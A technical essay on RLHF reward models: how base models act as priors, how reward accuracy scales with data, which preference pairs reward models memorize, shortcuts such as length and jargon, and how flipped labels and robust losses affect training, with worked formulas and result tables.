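In RLHF, the starting model influences the policy in two ways. First, it acts directly as a prior, because the formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, with e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood. If the reward model scores two answers equally, the best policy keeps the same odds between them as the starting model. Second, when the scores differ, they come from a reward model that has inherited preferences of its own.

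In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the combined effect in the policies themselves. They described situations, such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star out of five, and had language models choose among eight replies of varying bluntness. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to conveying the truth, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across. They trained policies from one Qwen and one Llama model, using each pairing of two feedback datasets and two training algorithms, for eight combinations in all.

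The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, models trained on UltraFeedback, whose designers wanted truthful answers that follow instructions, put more weight on information than models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, which emphasizes harmlessness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama with either dataset and either algorithm.

Reinforcement learning did bring all four policies to about the same value on one measure, how much they favored seeming informative over seeming kind. They ended at roughly 0.7 on a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative), possibly because all four had trained against the same reward model. Training lasted only one pass, so the study doesn't rule out slower convergence on the other measures.

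### More data and larger models

Most studies of how reward models improve with more data measure accuracy rather than how well the models learn particular values. The earliest estimate for language models comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining another 5 points from data alone would have taken about 1.5 million comparisons in total. Accuracy could not have kept rising at that rate for long, because a model with 6.7 billion parameters was already close to the accuracy of a single human labeler.

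Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did the same with four public datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The gain on new pairs from the same source varied by dataset and was largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7 percent per doubling. Larger models gained less from each doubling.

These gains often did not carry over to RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and tasks, adding more pairs from the same source did not help, and sometimes it made the results worse. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat at every size, and SafeRLHF gave the best on safety, where 10,000 of its pairs beat 140,000 from Anthropic's dialogue data. Random labeling errors probably do not explain these results, since most reward models kept at least 90 percent of their accuracy after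 Shen and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels.

Far larger datasets have produced similar results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources. In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial model. Adding pairs that people and language models had checked and relabeled kept improving it, and a model trained on 290,000 of these pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Labels from annotators who only read the responses raised the average score by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who followed a detailed protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2.

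The starting model still affected scores at this scale. Liu and colleagues trained their main reward models on the same 26 million checked pairs. Across seven benchmarks, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 percent and the one built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. With more data, models of all sizes got steadily better at detecting answers that contained planted errors or were well written but off topic. On questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on only some tests, and the smallest model improved on none. On subjective preferences, no model improved with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Stack Exchange votes conflict with what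 those tests reward, such as longer answers.

They then trained these models further on ordinary preference data. The table shows the largest model's percent accuracy on two of the tests, after adjusting for style.

| Later preference data | Code, ordinary start | Code, after forum votes | Math, ordinary start | Math, after forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 60.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
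| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 67.3 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 72.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 83.0 |

Training on forum votes first helped most when later feedback was scarce, as one would expect of a prior. But the datasets differed in content as well as in the amount of feedback, and on some other tests training on the votes made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

*VaPR* (2025) suggests that a strong prior can also slow learning, so that a model may need more feedback before it changes much. It trained vision-language models on 3,000 to 30,000 preference pairs. Older LLaVA models gained substantially from the first 3,000 pairs, while stronger Qwen models gained little at first and more as the data grew.

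*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of responses, p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt, and K is how far the policy may diverge from its starting point. The second term reflects the limited number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contains no information about any others, so their expected quality is the average. The policy can therefore gain only by choosing among the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are about 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

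Because of the logarithm, the possible gain grows slowly. If K is not the limit, going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about a third. In a test of the law, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labelers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The theory assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another, so it leaves out everything a pretrained network has learned about which responses are alike. The reward models in the test had learned such similarities, but their gains still grew at the slow rate the theory predicts.

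### Which errors more feedback corrects

These studies are consistent with the view that more feedback corrects a model on what the feedback covers, while the rest depends on the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly describes a reward model as underdetermined outside what its data cover.

Feedback does cover length, because every large dataset has some pairs in which the shorter answer won. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model got 82 percent of new pairs right when the longer answer was better, but only 57 percent when the shorter one was. As training continued, accuracy stayed level on the first kind and slowly rose on the second. Because the model was tested on new pairs and saw each training pair only once, it must have learned something better than length. Liu and colleagues had similar results. On a test in which style favors the wrong answer, their earlier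 reward model, built from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 49.3 percent. Their new one, built from the same language model but trained on 26 million pairs, scored 86.5 percent.

Ordinary feedback hardly covers political opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and tracked how often the answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on each topic. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, changed these positions early and sometimes strongly. Training one Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training.

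Subsequent training on UltraFeedback changed positions less, and Bhatia and colleagues found that this was because the preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same positions. In terms of the linear reward model, the entry for political position in d is close to zero in every pair, so gradient descent barely changes its weight, however many pairs there are. They call the resulting changes minimal, which is accurate for DPO, since it moved no position by more than 13 points on the three topics they report. But SimPO, another algorithm, raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, so preference training can evidently also shift opinions on which the paired responses barely differ. When the researchers built pairs whose two responses took clearly different positions, training did change the models' positions, by amounts that depended on the algorithm.

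A reward model can benefit from what its starting model has already learned. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same small dataset, HelpSteer2. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3 to 14 percent. They also compared reward models built from versions of Llama 3.1 8B from before and after supervised fine-tuning. The one built from the earlier version got 64.7 percent of the safety pairs right, and the one built from a later version got 84.9 percent, although both were trained on the same preference labels. *RewardBench 2* likewise reports that specific skills from a language model's earlier training seem to carry over to the reward model.

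## What reward models have been found to memorize

A reward model can fit a preference label by using a concept from pretraining, following a shortcut, or memorizing the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues measured which pairs reward models memorize and what those pairs have in common. Strongly memorized pairs were rare. On new pairs, the models relied heavily on simple features, such as length, and on clues to how the dataset was made.

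### The memorization map

The researchers used two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people judged answers to their own prompts. In PRISM, a user first scored up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models, and the model whose answer scored highest wrote both answers in each later turn. PRISM yields 57,900 pairs. Community Alignment yields 137,000, from about 770 people in India and the United States who wrote in English. In that dataset, a single model wrote all four answers to each prompt, and the user only picked the best one.

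In each of the 25 training runs per dataset, Llama-3.2-1B first learned the chat format by imitating the preferred answers, then trained on the preference labels with low-rank adapters. Each pair was included in 20 runs and held out of the other five. A pair's training probability is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the user's choice, and its held-out probability is the average from the other five. The pair's memorization value is the difference between the two.

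A memorization map plots each pair's training probability on the horizontal axis and its held-out probability on the vertical axis. Pairs in the top right corner get a high probability whether or not the models trained on them, while pairs in the bottom right corner get one only from models that did. Most pairs were on the right side, with the densest cluster in the top right corner and few near the bottom right. A few pairs had slightly negative memorization values, meaning that models gave them a lower probability after training on them. The researchers attribute this to noise.

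The models still made many errors. After three passes over the data, they ranked 63 percent of held-out pairs correctly on PRISM and 69 percent on Community Alignment. Many of the pairs they got wrong could have fallen in the bottom right corner, but few did, so the models must have either been unsure about most of these pairs or failed to fit them even in training.

To find out what determines a pair's place on the map, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of every response, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it did what the user asked. They added the datasets' records of who the user was and which model wrote each answer. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's position from the differences between its two responses. The network explained 56 percent of the variation (R²) in training probability on PRISM and 63 percent on Community Alignment. The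 figures were 52 and 38 percent for held-out probability, and 39 and 33 percent for memorization. About two-thirds of the variation in memorization remains unexplained, though some of it is noise that no feature could predict.

The table shows how much the main groups of features contributed to these predictions on average. The figures come from SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features behind it. A larger number means more influence.

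| Feature group | PRISM: training | PRISM: held-out | PRISM: memorization | Community: training | Community: held-out | Community: memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
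| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

### Memorization of easy pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorized clear preferences more than close ones, although one might expect them to learn rules for the clear cases. On PRISM, the further apart a user had scored two answers, the higher the pair's training probability was, while its held-out probability hardly changed except at the extremes. The models became confident about clear preferences only after training on those particular pairs. The researchers call this misallocated memorization, and suggest that widening the reward margin on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the Bradley-Terry loss.

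That explanation is doubtful, because the plain Bradley-Terry loss hardly changes the model's scores for a pair it already ranks confidently. On PRISM, a likelier cause is that the researchers included the strength of preference in the loss. As in Llama 2's loss, they subtracted an amount from the reward margin, here between 0 and 1, with more subtracted for stronger preferences. If a pair with a weak preference reaches a margin of 1, the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.73. A pair with the strongest preference needs a margin of 2 to reach the same loss, which raises the probability to 0.88. Some of the effect would therefore appear even if the model treated all pairs alike.

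The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, and the relationship was even stronger. But users in that dataset gave no scores, so the researchers estimated preference strength from cases where several people saw the same prompt and answers. When those people disagree, the training data contains the same pair with opposite labels, and no reward model can give both labels a high probability, whatever its capacity. This alone would make the training probability higher when users agree.

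Some evidence for misallocation avoids both problems. PRISM asked users to discuss controversial subjects in some of their conversations, and the models memorized pairs from these conversations slightly less than pairs from unguided ones. But the paper's appendix reports that strength of preference by itself explains 30 percent of the variation in held-out probability on PRISM, nearly as much as the 36 percent for training probability. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that held-out performance barely depends on strength of preference. The models probably memorize many easy pairs, but these experiments don't establish that the preference loss is the reason.

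### Clues to how the dataset was made

On PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never saw the writers' names, so they must have picked up differences in style. They ranked the 21 writers in nearly the same order as the users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 (1 would mean identical orders). When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular writer, the held-out probability fell sharply and the training probability only moderately. The reward models had learned which writers users usually preferred and had memorized exceptions to that pattern.

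Recognizing which model wrote an answer can help a reward model judge quality, because better language models write better answers on average. But it doesn't help when both answers come from the same model, and the reward models did worse on such pairs. In RLHF, the policy writes every answer that the reward model scores, so recognizing the writer is of little help there.

On Community Alignment, the user's background was the second most important group of features for memorization. This was mostly due to the 14 percent of users with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models did much worse on these users' pairs when those pairs were left out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the group did not differ in English proficiency or choice of topics, but that nearly all of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to add less educated users.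 They conclude that the reward models memorized something specific to that group.

The data can't separate the effect of education from that of recruitment, because almost everyone in the second wave belonged to this group. Noisier labels are another possible explanation. The reward models were also worse on this group's pairs after training on them, as one would expect if more of the labels contradicted any general rule.

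### Length, compliance and their exceptions

Length and compliance affected the models' rankings more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models apply a simple rule to pairs they haven't seen, and training on a pair partly overrides it. On PRISM, the models tended to rank a pair correctly without having seen it when the preferred answer was longer and more complex, and were more likely to need training on the pair when the preferred answer was shorter and simpler. The effect grew steadily with the difference. This resembles the company's hypothetical network, which scores answers by length and memorizes 300 exceptions.

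The length rule may not always hold. Different measures of length gave conflicting results on Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers.

The models also favored answers that did what the user asked. In 35 percent of PRISM pairs, only one of the two responses fully complied, and pairs in which the user preferred that response were easier with or without training. The models were more likely to have memorized a pair when the preferred answer contained a disclaimer. Pairs in which the user preferred a refusal were hard for the models even after training, but this evidence is thinner because fewer than 1,000 pairs contrasted an outright refusal with another kind of answer. Users preferred a non-English answer in a small number of pairs, and the models did badly on the held-out ones but not on the ones used in training.

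Flattery had less effect than one might expect. The largest effect came from answers that accept the user's framing of a question. When only the preferred answer did this, the held-out probability fell in both datasets. The models had apparently learned to score such answers lower, and they memorized cases where users preferred them.

The researchers had thought of all these features in advance. To look for others, they adapted a method from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each input with a few features from a longer list. Here the inputs were the differences between two responses, and a language model put the features into words. On PRISM, pairs that the models got right either way had long, neutral answers that did as the user asked. In the strongly memorized pairs, the preferred answers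 were brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs in the middle of the map included answers that took sides on political questions, where different users may want different things.

These results agree with the first analysis but aren't fully independent of it, because the researchers also trained the autoencoder to tell regions of the map apart. They had trouble reproducing the features Movva and colleagues reported, and on Community Alignment they found few clear differences between regions. They describe the results as tentative.

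### How reliable the measurements are

Five held-out runs per pair are enough to estimate averages over thousands of pairs, but too few to judge a single pair. If a pair's held-out probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.09. Some pairs would then fall near the memorized corner of the map by chance, so the true number of strongly memorized pairs may be even smaller than it appears on the map.

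Holding out whole users also changes what the memorization value measures. If someone always prefers short answers, a reward model could learn this from that person's other pairs and get a new one right without having seen it. But because all the person's pairs are held out together, the improvement would count as memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues reply that memorization values vary much more among one user's pairs than between users. Differences between users are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the results, although individual taste could still contribute.

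The amount of memorization also depends on how the model is trained. The researchers deliberately trained past the best point by making three passes over the data, whereas most developers stop after one, so ordinary reward models have probably memorized less. But the researchers also used adapters, which earlier studies found lead to less memorization than training all the weights.

Model size made little difference within the range tested. The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, using ten training runs. The larger model memorized slightly more and was hardly better on held-out pairs, and the same groups of features predicted its memorization. The researchers don't extend this conclusion to models above ten billion parameters. Much more data may also change the result, as Liu and colleagues' large gains on a test of style suggest.

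More fundamentally, the feature analysis finds associations, not causes. Long answers also tend to contain more information, so a model that seems to reward length may be responding to content. Separating the two requires changing one feature of an answer while keeping the rest the same.

### Shortcuts in edited answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they had each new answer rewritten to remove the added feature and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team used the majority judgment. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

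The reward models chose the list-like answer 89.5 percent of the time and the longer one 60.1 percent. Their preference for lists was close to people's, and they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than guessing. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed on 39.4 percent. People chose the flattering answer about 50 percent of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. Language models tested as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time.

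The training data contained only weak versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when just one answer used jargon, the label favored that answer 54.4 percent of the time. The figure for lists was 65.5 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues infer that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data. The test can exaggerate the amplification because it counts which answer scores higher, not by how much. If two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model with even a tiny preference for jargon will score the one with jargon higher every time.

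Exaggeration can't explain why the models and people disagreed about direction, though. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

The team then fine-tuned the reward models on additional pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4 to 5 points for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued to begin with. Training on exceptions to a shortcut can therefore weaken it, but adding them indiscriminately can overcorrect. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed both the shortcuts and their partial removal.

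Reward models can be expected to rely partly on simple features, because people's choices do too. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that five to ten concepts, such as an answer having several paragraphs and headers, account for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. For instance, if the two answers to a prompt never differ in honesty, no one can tell from the labels whether annotators care about it, and annotators will choose based on more obvious features.

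### Lower scores on unfamiliar prompts

If reward models depend on the details of their training data, they should do worse on unfamiliar prompts. *RewardBench 2* seems to confirm this. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this as evidence that performance falls when a test excludes prompts similar to those in training data.

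Two problems weaken the comparison. The benchmark's team checked its prompts for overlap with 20 tests of finished chatbots, not with the data used to train reward models. The format is also harder, since a model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four instead of two. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any single bad one 90 percent of the time would rank it above all three bad ones only 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent. The format would then lower its score by 17 points even if the prompts were equally familiar.

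Scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the benchmark's team had trained itself. The team suggests that developers may have adapted their models to the old version, which is a kind of overfitting by developers even if no model memorized a test pair. When the team used reward models to train policies, a policy ended up significantly worse if its reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the policy was trained on prompts from another collection. Starting the policy and the reward model from different models did even more harm, so unfamiliar prompts are only one reason why a reward model with a good test score may not produce a good policy.

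### Learning the annotator

A model can also learn to recognize the people who produced its data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) studied language-understanding datasets whose annotators wrote the examples. From the text alone, models could identify the most productive contributors to CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (F1 penalizes both missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). On another dataset, MNLI, the scores were below 0.5. Models answered more accurately when given the writer's identity, and they failed to generalize to examples by people absent from their training data.

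Reward models can similarly learn to recognize individuals in preference datasets where users write their own prompts. PRISM has about 41 pairs per user and Community Alignment about 178. If a developer splits the pairs at random, the same people appear in both the training and test sets, and a reward model that has learned their individual tastes will score higher than it would on new users. Holding out whole users, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, prevents this. Background influenced the results much more for Community Alignment than for PRISM. Having more pairs per person could explain this by making people easier to recognize, but so could the second recruitment wave.

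Individual annotators' habits can be stable enough to learn on purpose. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to reproduce how particular annotators label pairs of sentences and explain their choices. Each of its two datasets had four annotators, who each provided hundreds of annotations, far more than a typical PRISM user does. New annotators with only a few examples remain a problem for the method.

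*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared labels from ordinary crowdworkers and experts. The two groups often disagreed about individual items, but their labels ranked the tested models in exactly the same order. A reward model learns from individual labels, so it would receive different training data from each group, and a developer who looked only at the ranking would miss this. One person's labels may also be inconsistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for distortions that arise when a rater's state changes during the work.

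### How much each problem costs on new pairs

A memorized label mainly affects the pair it belongs to, while a shortcut affects every new pair in which it favors the wrong answer. Accuracy figures from Verhoeven and colleagues give a rough idea of how much memorization lowers accuracy by comparison. Between the first and third passes, as the models fitted more of their training pairs, held-out accuracy fell from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment.

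Many more errors were already present after one pass, when the models had seen each pair only once. If 16 percent of labels are wrong, as agreement between annotators in other datasets suggests, a reward model with exactly the right values would match about 84 percent of them. The models fell short of that by 19 points on PRISM and 12 on Community Alignment. The errors are concentrated where we would expect shortcuts to cause them, such as pairs in which the user preferred the shorter answer or the less popular writer. Shortcuts can't explain all the errors, though, because some comparisons are too difficult for a small model and some depend on personal taste.

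The two problems are also connected, because once a model has memorized the exceptions to a shortcut, further training does less to correct the shortcut. Removing the few strongly memorized pairs from the data could even make the model rely on the shortcut more, because many of those pairs are the only evidence against it.

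## What wrong labels do, and how training can correct for them

Any preference dataset contains some wrong labels. The harm they do depends less on their number than on whether they follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out across similar pairs, but if most annotators make the same mistake in the same circumstances, the reward model learns it as if it were a value.

### Random flips and systematic errors

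Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the answers are. The share of labels that favor A becomes

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), so q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as p. The majority label is still right, but its lead shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. Collecting about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels makes up for the smaller lead. That is about 6 times as many when 30 percent of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40 percent are.

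Labeling errors have a different effect when they depend on the answers. The more honest answer is longer in all but 300 of the company's 10,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of labels that each rule matches under three kinds of labeling.

| Labels | Scoring by honesty | Scoring by length |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 97 |
| 30 percent flipped at random | 70 | 68.8 |
| Labelers choose the longer answer in the 300 exceptions | 97 | 100 |

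Honesty still fits the labels best after 3,000 random errors, but 300 systematic errors are enough to make length fit them perfectly. Length would fit better than honesty once labelers got 151 of the 300 exceptions wrong. More labels from the same people, including a held-out test set, would also support the wrong rule.

### Tests with flipped labels

Most experiments on wrong labels flip labels at random because this is easy to do. Shen and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in four datasets and trained four language models on each. The resulting reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, and accuracy generally held up until 30 to 40 percent of labels were flipped.

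These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy was 70 percent, keeping 79 percent of it means an accuracy of 55 percent, and guessing would have kept 71 percent. The worst result came from Llama2-7B trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The chat version, which is the same size, kept 93 percent on the same data, so size alone can't explain the difference. It had already gone through RLHF, partly on HH-RLHF itself, so it may have needed to learn less from the corrupted labels.

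The flips had a clearer effect on confidence. As the share of flipped labels grew, the reward models gave preferred answers probabilities closer to 0.5. A model that learns the overall pattern in the labels should behave this way. If 90 percent of people prefer an answer and 30 percent of labels flip, only 66 percent of the labels favor that answer, so 0.66 is the best estimate of the probability that the next label will favor it.

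Lower confidence shrinks the reward margins between answers without changing which answer ranks first. When 30 percent of labels are flipped, a true reward margin of 1 becomes 0.37 and a margin of 4 becomes 0.81, so the larger margin goes from four times the smaller one to about twice. A policy trained on these scores gains less reward by choosing an excellent answer over one that is only slightly better than the alternative, even though the reward model's accuracy is unchanged.

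A reward model could withstand flipped labels because the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, or because training stops before the model has fitted the wrong ones. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, provide some evidence on this because they trained for five passes over the data, which gave the model repeated chances to fit any wrong labels. They used about 8,700 pairs from HelpSteer2, where annotators rate how much better one answer is on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Their loss uses learned thresholds to divide reward margins into these levels. To test this loss, they replaced some labels with levels drawn at random.

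| Labels replaced at random | Labels that now favor the wrong answer | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 |

The middle column is calculated by treating the original labels as correct. It is much lower than the first column because a randomly chosen level has a three in seven chance of favoring the right answer and a one in seven chance of a tie. The run with 75 percent replacement is therefore the closest to the test by Shen and colleagues, and it kept 86 percent of the clean score. Reward models evidently tolerate a good deal of random error, even after five passes.

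However, five passes were not enough to memorize the errors. When all the labels were random, the model's accuracy on its training labels hardly improved. The image networks in the 2016 experiment fitted random labels completely, but they trained until they had done so. The two explanations are therefore still hard to separate, because most labels must be correct for the model to find the right pattern at all, and limited training then keeps it from fitting the exceptions. Neither experiment shows what happens to a reward model that has fitted every flipped label, though the image networks that Arpit and colleagues trained had become less accurate by that point.

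Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their method is robust to "systematic shift noise". They tested this by moving labels one level up or down, and scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 even when every label had moved. But they chose the direction at random for each label, so the errors had no consistent direction. A move of one level also can't reverse a preference, since a label of +1 becomes either +2 or a tie. The result shows that small errors in the strength of a preference do little damage, but it doesn't show whether the method is robust to biases that annotators share.

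### A guarantee for short training

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that early training can find the right rule even when some labels are randomly flipped. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and related losses. They represent each prompt by its features, the numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. The features form two clusters around different directions, and the correct answer is, for example, "yes" in one cluster and "no" in the other. Each label flips with probability e, and training changes only the output layer.

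The first training step moves the output weights along the difference between two averages, the average features of prompts labeled "yes" and of prompts labeled "no". Flips put some prompts in the wrong average, which shrinks this difference by a factor of 1 − 2e but doesn't turn it in another direction. Chance variation does turn it, but less and less as the number of examples N grows. The weights therefore start out in nearly the right direction if

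e ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

Here γ measures how tightly the features cluster, and C depends on how far apart the clusters are. Below this threshold, the error rate on new prompts is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of features. For tight clusters in a large network, this bound is close to zero. With looser or less separated clusters, the model needs more data to withstand the same flip rate. At e = ½, the labels contain no information, and the expected error is one half.

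Tests on language models showed the same tendencies. Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over collections of statements that express or reject an attitude. The centers of the feature clusters were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make a certain kind of trade, but only 5.1 apart for the desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the first attitude held up until a higher share of labels was flipped, while accuracy on the second soon began to decline steadily. A smaller Llama model separated both attitudes less and tolerated fewer flips, while a version trained to follow instructions separated them more and tolerated more flips. The harm from wrong labels thus depends partly on whether pretraining has already given the model a clear representation of what the labels are about.

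The guarantee holds only near the start of training. For DPO, the formal conditions imply that the guarantee ends before any pair's reward margin reaches 0.02, when the model still gives every preferred answer a probability of about 0.5. The conditions also involve very large constants. Taken literally, they require the two cluster centers to be more than 157 degrees apart and the dataset to have at least 26 billion examples. The theorem is better understood as an explanation of why early training withstands flipped labels than as a guarantee for any real dataset.

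It deliberately excludes training to convergence, where the outcome can be the opposite. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so its output layer alone can fit any labels on about 4,096 examples. If it fits every label, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin solution, which ranks every flipped pair in the wrong order.

### Label smoothing and the robust loss

Developers can also change the loss to allow for wrong labels. Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e instead of with certainty:

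loss = −(1 − e) log sigmoid(Δ) − e log sigmoid(−Δ)

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − e). It is zero when sigmoid(Δ) = 1 − e, so the loss is lowest at a margin of

Δ = ln((1 − e)/e)

At e = 0.2, the target margin is 1.39. The margin no longer grows without limit, so a model that memorizes a wrong label ends up with a margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction instead of 10 or 20. This target is the same for every pair throughout training, unlike the soft labels of Zhu and colleagues, which change as the model learns.

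Label smoothing has a cost, because it corrects for flips that have already lowered the model's confidence. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call this a bias and propose a loss without it. Write ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Their robust loss is

robust loss = [(1 − e) ℓ(Δ) − e ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e)

To check that it is unbiased, take a pair whose correct margin is Δ. With probability 1 − e the label is right and the loss is as above. With probability e the label is flipped, and ℓ(Δ) and ℓ(−Δ) trade places. On average, the terms with ℓ(−Δ) cancel and the rest add up to

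[(1 − e)² − e²] ℓ(Δ) / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(Δ)

Averaged over all the ways the labels could have flipped, the loss is what it would have been with clean labels.

The table compares the three losses when 90 percent of people prefer one answer and 20 percent of labels then flip. The true margin is 2.20. The middle column is for a model that gives many similar pairs the same margin, and the last column is for a model that fits each pair separately.

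| Loss | Margin shared by many similar pairs | Margin when each pair is fitted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.05 | no limit |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Robust loss | 2.20 | no limit |

The robust loss is the only one that recovers the true margin when pairs share it, but it makes memorization worse. As Δ grows, ℓ(Δ) approaches zero and ℓ(−Δ) grows like Δ, so the robust loss falls towards −eΔ/(1 − 2e). A model that can fit every pair can therefore lower the loss without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the push on each pair is e/(1 − 2e) stronger than under the ordinary loss, so it never fades to zero. At e = 0.2, the added push is 1/3, and a separately adjustable margin reaches 10 after 26 units of time, compared with about 22,000 under the ordinary loss.

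Being unbiased doesn't prevent this, because the robust loss is unbiased only when averaged over possible label flips with the weights held fixed. Training fits the weights to one particular set of flips. If a pair's label is wrong, the robust loss pushes that pair's margin in the wrong direction, and harder than the ordinary loss would. Correct labels on similar pairs can cancel this push only if they affect the same weights, so a network that stores each pair separately loses that cancellation.

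Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that rules this case out by assuming limits on the weights and scores. For a policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, the error in the learned weights is at most proportional to

(1/(1 − 2e)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of weights and n the number of preference pairs. Flips therefore multiply the error by 1.7 at e = 0.2 and by 5 at e = 0.4. But the bound is informative only if there are far more pairs than weights. With the 22.5 million adapter weights and 57,900 pairs that Verhoeven and colleagues used, √(d/n) is about 20. For neural networks, the bound has a further term that doesn't vanish with more data.

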